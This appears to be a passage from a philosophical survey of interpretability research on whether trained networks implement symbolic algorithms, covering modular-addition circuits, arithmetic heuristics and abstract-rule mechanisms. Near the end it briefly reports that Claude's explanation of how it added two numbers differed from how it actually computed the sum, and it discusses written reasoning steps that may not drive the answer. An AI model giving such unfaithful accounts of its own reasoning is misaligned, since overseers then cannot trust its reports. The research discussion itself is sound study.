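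For example, suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike, and we think she does so by comparing each pair first. If she can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, we should expect her to do the same task with pairs of arrows. Similarly, an explanation of how a model compares prices should still hold when the prices are in Turkish lira. The map that failed on new names does badly by this standard, even if the network technically implements the algorithm.

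This is reasonable, but not every prediction is a good test. Column addition and a lookup table give the same answers to all two-digit sums, so a network's success on new two-digit sums doesn't favour either. Even predictions about swaps may not be enough if the new inputs are too similar to the old ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested their false matches on inputs they hadn't used in the search, and the matches still held. It would be better to test predictions about the mistakes a network makes, what happens when we remove a part, or how it handles a different kind of input.

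The approach also leaves the original dispute unsettled. Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about implementation because they thought symbolic algorithms explained thought. If almost every network implements some symbolic algorithm, their disagreement with Chalmers becomes one about explanation, and settling it requires standards for good explanations that neither side has chosen to favor its own view.

### Looking at what a network learns next

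The philosopher John Morrison has proposed that a network implements an algorithm because of how quickly it learns other input-output mappings. Networks with the same outputs may differ in how quickly they learn these other mappings.

Suppose two networks add two-digit numbers perfectly. One has a part that represents the carry, while the other stores an answer for every sum. We retrain both to leave out the carry from the ones column, so that 36 + 59 gives 85. The first network only has to stop the carry from affecting the tens digit, while the second has to change its answers to 45% of the sums, so we would expect the first to learn faster. On Morrison's view, facts like this would make it true that the first network uses a carry and the second does not.

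Unlike the swap tests, this proposal doesn't let us produce a favourable result by choosing a clever translation, because a translation changes how we describe a network but not how quickly it learns. The proposal also fits the earlier point that two networks with identical weights should implement the same algorithms, since they would learn equally quickly from the same training.

However, how quickly a network learns depends on its training method, its number of spare units and the order of the examples, as well as on its present computation. With a different training method, the second network might catch up with the first, although neither would have changed how it adds. We would also have to decide which new tasks to use, and different algorithms may lead to the same predictions about many of them. Some networks can't learn at all. The binary adder with hand-chosen weights would still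 implement column addition if it were built into a chip with permanently fixed weights. Morrison could reply that what matters is how such a network would learn if its weights could change, but we established what the adder does without considering this.

It therefore seems better to treat fast learning as evidence of implementation than to define implementation by it. Geiger, Harding and Icard take a similar position. They count predicting further learning as one aim of explanation, but think a notion of implementation that doesn't depend on learning is useful.

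### What follows for the denial

Chalmers's claim that the most interesting networks never implement symbolic algorithms is false if we allow every translation. For example, a language model that meets the theorem's assumptions implements an algorithm that computes a carry whenever the prompt contains a sum and then looks up the model's exact output in a table. This doesn't help the symbolic side, because the same model also implements algorithms that use other intermediate variables or none, and the table contains everything we wanted to explain.

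With stricter rules, the denial is a substantive claim, but its truth can depend on which rules we choose. For example, the trained networks that compare pairs matched the algorithm with two comparisons perfectly after a rotation, but not when each variable needed its own units. The denial is therefore probably false for these networks if we allow rotations and plausible if we don't. Chalmers's definition doesn't specify which rule to use. His interest in distributed representations gives him a reason to accept rotations, since a definition that required separate units would exclude most trained networks before anyone had examined them.

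Rotations are a reasonable starting point because later layers can use the variables that rotations find, but they can miss non-linear variables and, under some conditions, produce false matches. So a match should also disappear in untrained networks, hold for new kinds of input, and involve activations that the network needs for the task. These checks aren't part of Chalmers's definition, but one can defend them without assuming that networks do or don't implement symbolic algorithms, because they would apply equally to a claim that a network implements a non-symbolic algorithm. Llama's supposed carry passes the swap test, but it involves activations that Llama doesn't need for the task, so it gives no good reason to think that Llama adds in columns.

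## What trained networks have been found to compute

Even if Llama doesn't add in columns, it may follow some other algorithm. To find out which algorithm a network uses, researchers often start with small networks and a task they can check on every input. They can then decide whether the network implements a proposed algorithm by checking whether it gives the algorithm's output on every input and whether its internal states follow the algorithm's steps.

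### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like hours, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping round at 59, a task with only 3,481 pairs to check. The networks usually arranged the numbers on several circles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found that such a network does modular addition by adding angles, a procedure now known as the Clock.

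With twelve numbers, neighbours on the circle are 30 degrees apart, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. It can then use the formulas for adding angles:

- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The number 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

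The Clock has to multiply coordinates of the two numbers. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that controls how much each position takes from the others. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention at a constant value, their network used a different procedure, which they called the Pizza. It averages the two points. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. The average for 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies at 195 degrees, on the same line through the centre. The averages for all pairs with the same sum lie on the same line, so the network only has to identify that line.

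Unlike the Clock, the Pizza cannot distinguish the sums of opposite pairs, because the average of two opposite numbers is always the centre of the circle. This is true of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although their sums are different. Nearly opposite pairs give a weak signal. The average for 10 and 3 is only 0.26 from the centre, compared with 0.97 for 6 and 7.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the procedures apart. When they isolated one circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. This network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another, so using several circles can correct the errors the Pizza makes on one. The network with learned attention got every sum right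 after a similar reduction.

### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. This works because the range contains 91 numbers, and 91 is 7 × 13.

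Since 59 is prime, it can't be split in this way, but a network can do something similar with circles. On one circle in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, consecutive numbers are 17 places apart. Numbers that differ by 7 are then neighbours, because 7 × 17 is 119, which is two full turns of 59 places plus one. A unit that responds strongly to 20 will also respond to 13 and 27. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and together the circles leave only one. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles a network needs for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern.

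Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, writing that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They trained hundreds of networks and also examined two from Zhong and colleagues, one presented as a Clock and the other as a Pizza. They looked at the inputs to the hidden units just after attention, where a Clock network should already have added the angles and produced a circle. Both kinds of network produced a filled disc, as the Pizza does, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation.

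This is strong evidence against the original account of the Clock networks. But it concerns the shape of the activations, and two procedures could produce similar shapes through different steps. Anyone who claims that Zhong and colleagues' two networks share an algorithm also has to explain why the distance between the numbers affected one network's scores much more than the other's. The disagreement is partly about how finely to distinguish algorithms. McCracken and colleagues describe theirs as a template that leaves the details open, so two networks could both implement it and still differ in those details.

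Researchers agree more about the scoring step. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes the established account, in which a network adds up the cosine scores from a few circles and picks the highest total. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a hidden unit in a trained model almost perfectly matched the pattern theory predicts for one such circle. The circles a network uses depend on chance, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random starting weights determine each unit's frequency. So two networks trained the same way can give the same answers through different intermediate states.

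### Whether angles and cosines are symbols

The Clock and the Pizza are algorithms with exact steps, but they are hard to classify as symbolic. The basic items the Clock computes with are cosines and sines, and neither identifies a number by itself. On a circle of twelve, for example, 2 and 10 both have a cosine of 0.5. The assignment of points to numbers is also not arbitrary, since swapping the points for 2 and 3 would make the Clock give wrong answers.

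A person could carry out the Clock with a pencil and a table of cosines, and every mark they wrote would be a symbol. But those symbols would stand for coordinates, not for the numbers from 0 to 58, which are the network's subject matter.

A coordinate does represent something about those numbers on a clock with only two positions, where the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Multiplying the cosines of two numbers gives the cosine of their sum. For example, two odd numbers add up to an even one, and −1 × −1 = 1. This is a symbolic step, although it uses the same formula as the rest of the Clock. With 59 numbers, no circle has only two positions, so no coordinate has such a simple meaning.

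The best-understood trained networks are thus subsymbolic in Chalmers's 2023 sense. They show that a network can follow an intelligible algorithm without following a symbolic one. But they are tiny, so they are weak evidence about the networks he calls "most interesting".

### Sums in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models use a form of the Clock for ordinary addition as well. In GPT-J, they describe four stages:

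1. The model represents both numbers on its clocks.
2. A few attention heads, the components that move information between positions, copy these patterns to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14.
3. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a pattern for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn that pattern into an answer.

At some layers, a nine-quantity pattern for the sum reproduced the effect of the activations better than a generic summary with 27 dimensions. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads accounted for 83.9% of the effect of all of them. These results are good evidence that the model represents the sum on clocks, but weaker evidence that it computed the sum by rotating them, because a model that looked up the answer could store it in the same form. Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled the activations of individual units with these patterns, which gives more direct evidence about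 the steps of the computation.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded instead that language models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many units each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of certain answers. For 226 − 68, one unit in the smaller Llama model responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others may respond because the first number is even. No single unit determines the answer, but together they give 158 the highest score.

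Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find components that accounted for 96% of the full model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough. They matched 91% of these units to at least one simple pattern. When they switched off all the units for one pattern, accuracy on prompts with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it usually fell less on other prompts.

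The 96% measures how strongly the reduced model favours the right answer on prompts that the full model got right. It doesn't mean that the heuristics explain 96% of what the model does with sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark's swaps also use only prompts that the full model got right. On their 10,000 sums, GPT-J got 80.5% right and Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, so neither model strictly implements the Clock or column addition.

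The two accounts may partly describe the same units. A unit that responds to even results is responding to a position on the two-step clock, and one that responds to results ending in 8 to a position on the ten-step clock. Nikankin and colleagues consider such periodic patterns only part of the mechanism. The accounts differ on how the model combines its information. In one, it rotates the clocks, which gives the right sum by a formula. In the other, it combines votes, which can fail when the votes for the right answer are too weak. Nikankin and colleagues found some evidence for such failures. When the model answered incorrectly, it had no shortage of relevant heuristics, but they gave the right answer slightly less support on average than when it answered correctly.

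Despite the paper's title, a bag of heuristics is an algorithm in the usual sense, since it applies all the rules, adds up the scores and chooses the highest. It also looks more symbolic than the Clock, because its rules are about even numbers and ranges, and single units represent them. Chalmers suspected that networks compute mostly through holistic operations on distributed patterns, and these units fit that suggestion badly. However, a unit counted as a match if it overlapped with a pattern by more than 60%, so a program that applied the rules exactly would not give the model's exact outputs. Such a program would also have few intermediate states to compare with the model's, because the rules are applied in no fixed order.

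Adding in columns would also be less direct for these models, because they read a number such as 226 as a single item and would have to extract its digits first. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read each digit separately might work differently.

Anthropic's account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 comes from the same research as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released. One path estimates the size of the answer and another finds its last digit. This method can work without a separate carry, because the size estimate already includes whatever a carry would have added. For example, if the first path narrows the answer to the numbers from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only one that ends in 5.

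If Claude works like this, it implements neither column addition nor the pure Clock. Its path for the last digit could be symbolic, since 6 and 9 always give 5, while its estimate of size is more like reading a position on a ruler. But the researchers traced these paths in a "replacement model". *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explains that this model replaces parts of the original with components that are easier to interpret but only approximate those parts. A step found in the replacement model is therefore a hypothesis about Claude that has to be confirmed by intervening on Claude itself.

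### Rules that apply to any word

Arithmetic may be an unfavourable test for symbolic theories, because numbers have sizes and last digits that a network can exploit. A rule that applies to arbitrary words offers fewer such shortcuts. Suppose a prompt contains "dog cat cat" and then "pen cup". To continue the pattern, a network has to notice that the third word repeats the second, whatever the words mean, and answer "cup".

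*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama3-70B, an openly available model, solves such problems in three stages. Early attention heads replace the words with abstract variables, so that "dog cat cat" becomes ABB. Heads in the middle layers continue the sequence of variables and predict that B comes next. Late heads then retrieve the word that B stands for. This closely resembles a symbolic program with variables, and Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning in neural networks depends on such mechanisms. If they are right, the capable networks that Chalmers had in mind contain parts that work symbolically, though this leaves open how much those parts contribute to the model's other abilities.

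In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on a small version of the task with meaningless tokens in place of words. In most experiments, each example followed the pattern ABA or ABB. To test whether a network used an abstract variable, they averaged its activations at the example's third token, once over ABA prompts and once over ABB prompts. They then took a new ABB prompt, subtracted the ABB average at that position and added the ABA average. In the example above, this should change the answer from "cup" to "pen". The flip rate is the proportion of prompts for which the answer changes to the one that fits the other pattern.

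The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| What varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Tokens that always had the same role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 | 5% | 500 | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

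With 200 examples, the networks failed to learn the task. The result for a vocabulary of 100 is more informative, because those networks answered new prompts correctly but still had a flip rate of only 5%. They apparently used statistics about particular tokens. Their flip rate rose sharply after much more training, so a network can change its method after it has learned to give the right answers, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

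Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each token appeared only as A or only as B, then tested them with the roles reversed. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 did well on prompts like those in training but failed on the reversed ones. Networks with larger vocabularies handled the reversal. So whether the behaviour of the small-vocabulary networks matched the rule depends on which prompts we include in the domain.

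The type of network mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb removed several features of transformers that might help them handle symbols. The flip rate stayed at 100% in two modified versions and averaged about 90% in a third. Even networks without attention, made only of ordinary layers of units, showed the same signs of a symbolic mechanism. This suggests that suitable data can lead quite different networks to implement symbolic algorithms.

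These small networks identified the rule with heads similar to those in Llama3-70B, but Li and Webb found that they applied it differently. They kept the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of the activation space and, depending on the rule, rotated these parts to put the correct token where the output layer would read it. Yet both mechanisms could implement the same coarse algorithm, which works out the rule and then outputs the first or second token. That algorithm is symbolic because it treats each token as a unit and ignores its internal pattern.

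A flip rate of 100% is strong evidence that a network uses a variable for the rule, but it doesn't test the whole algorithm. Li and Webb changed the activations at every layer at once, so the flip rate doesn't show the order of the network's steps. A complete test would also exchange the two stored tokens. They measured most of the flip rates when accuracy first reached 95%, when a network may still make mistakes that following the rule would avoid. These networks are still among the best candidates for trained networks that implement a symbolic algorithm, though a very short one.

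Language models also need to track which things belong together, which is called variable binding. After reading that Ann drinks tea and Bob drinks coffee, a model has to connect Ann with tea rather than coffee. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt identified a mechanism for this, the binding ID, which works like a tag that a person and the matching drink share. Li and Webb trained networks on a similar task and again found that varied data determined whether the mechanism emerged, while the type of network had no effect. Such a tag partly serves the function of a symbolic variable, because it can link any two items.

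### Learning a procedure exactly

Networks compiled from programs meet both conditions by design, whereas trained networks usually make some mistakes. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that training can also produce exact execution in an idealised case. The networks learn to add and multiply binary numbers, and to execute an instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps to another part of the program if the result is negative. Any computer program can be written with this instruction alone.

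Each training example gives the networks one local rule, such as "if a column contains 1 and 1, write 0 and record a carry", rather than a whole sum and its answer. Forty examples are enough for numbers with ten binary digits, although there are more than a million pairs of such numbers. To add, the system gives the network the current digits and carries, rounds each output to 0 or 1, and feeds the result back in. One pass adds the digits in each column, another moves the carries to the left, and the two alternate until nothing changes.

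The states between passes are the states of a binary addition algorithm, so the system meets both conditions with high probability. It is therefore a trained system that implements a symbolic algorithm, but only under strong assumptions:

- The network has infinitely many hidden units.
- The system averages the outputs of many separately trained networks, and the number it needs grows with the square of the number of digits.
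- The training examples use a special encoding that limits interference between the rules.
- The memory has a fixed size, so longer numbers require new training.

The most important assumption here is that the trainers supply the steps. A network that discovered carrying from only sums and their answers would support symbolic theories much more strongly. Back de Luca and colleagues leave open whether exact learning is possible when a network must infer the basic instructions from partial information. Their proof therefore shows that training can produce a symbolic algorithm, but not that ordinary training does.

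In addition, it takes the whole loop to implement the algorithm. The network carries out one pass, the rounding removes its small errors, and the repetition combines the passes into an algorithm. Without the rounding, an error of 0.1 in a carry could grow from one pass to the next.

### When a model writes out the steps

A language model that shows its work has a similar loop. It writes a line, and that line becomes part of its input for the next one. To add 478 and 256, it might write:

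1. 8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 1.
2. 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1.
3. 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 734.

An abstraction map can take the state of column addition from the latest complete line of the model's text, without using anything inside the model. If the lines are right for every sum in the chosen domain, the model and its text together meet the conditions for implementing column addition. The model can get 8 + 6 = 14 from a clock, a set of heuristics or a table, because that is a single step in column addition. Without the text, the same model might add in a different way.

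But even if the lines are correct, the model may not use them to get the answer. It may have worked out 734 before writing anything, then produced the lines that usually accompany such an answer. In Anthropic's example of 36 + 59, Claude's account of its calculation differed from how it had calculated, but Claude gave that account after answering. Lines written before the answer could affect it, so we have to test whether they do.

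To test whether the model uses the written carry, we change "carry 1" to "carry 0" in the first line and let the model continue. Column addition would then give 7 + 5 = 12 in the second line and 724 as the answer. If the model also answers 724, it uses the written carry. If it still answers 734 without comment, the written carry probably had no effect, just as the variable D₁ has no effect in the circuit that works out its answer separately.

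A careful model might instead notice that 8 + 6 is 14, point out the mistake and restore the carry. Column addition has no step for checking an earlier line, so we would have to describe a larger algorithm that includes checking, or limit the claim to runs in which nobody tampers with the text. A test that counts every answer of 734 as evidence against the use of written steps would penalise the models that check their work best.

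Long tasks raise another difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, one moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a simple algorithm gives every move. Suppose a model follows this algorithm but makes independent mistakes at a constant rate:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistake at 99.9% per move | At 99.99% per move |
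|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

A model that solves the puzzle with five discs and always fails with twenty may therefore be following the same procedure in both cases. The failure shows that it doesn't strictly implement the algorithm for twenty discs, but not that it uses a different method for five. A more informative test is to find the first wrong move, put the puzzle back into the correct state and see whether the model continues correctly. A model that follows the procedure but occasionally slips should make errors that look random, while one that only remembers solutions to small puzzles should keep failing once the positions become unfamiliar.

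The limit on how much a model can write also matters, because a model with room for 50,000 moves can't list a million, however well it follows the algorithm. It could instead write a short program that prints the moves and have a computer run it. The complete list would then be evidence that the model can describe the algorithm, but the computer would be implementing it.
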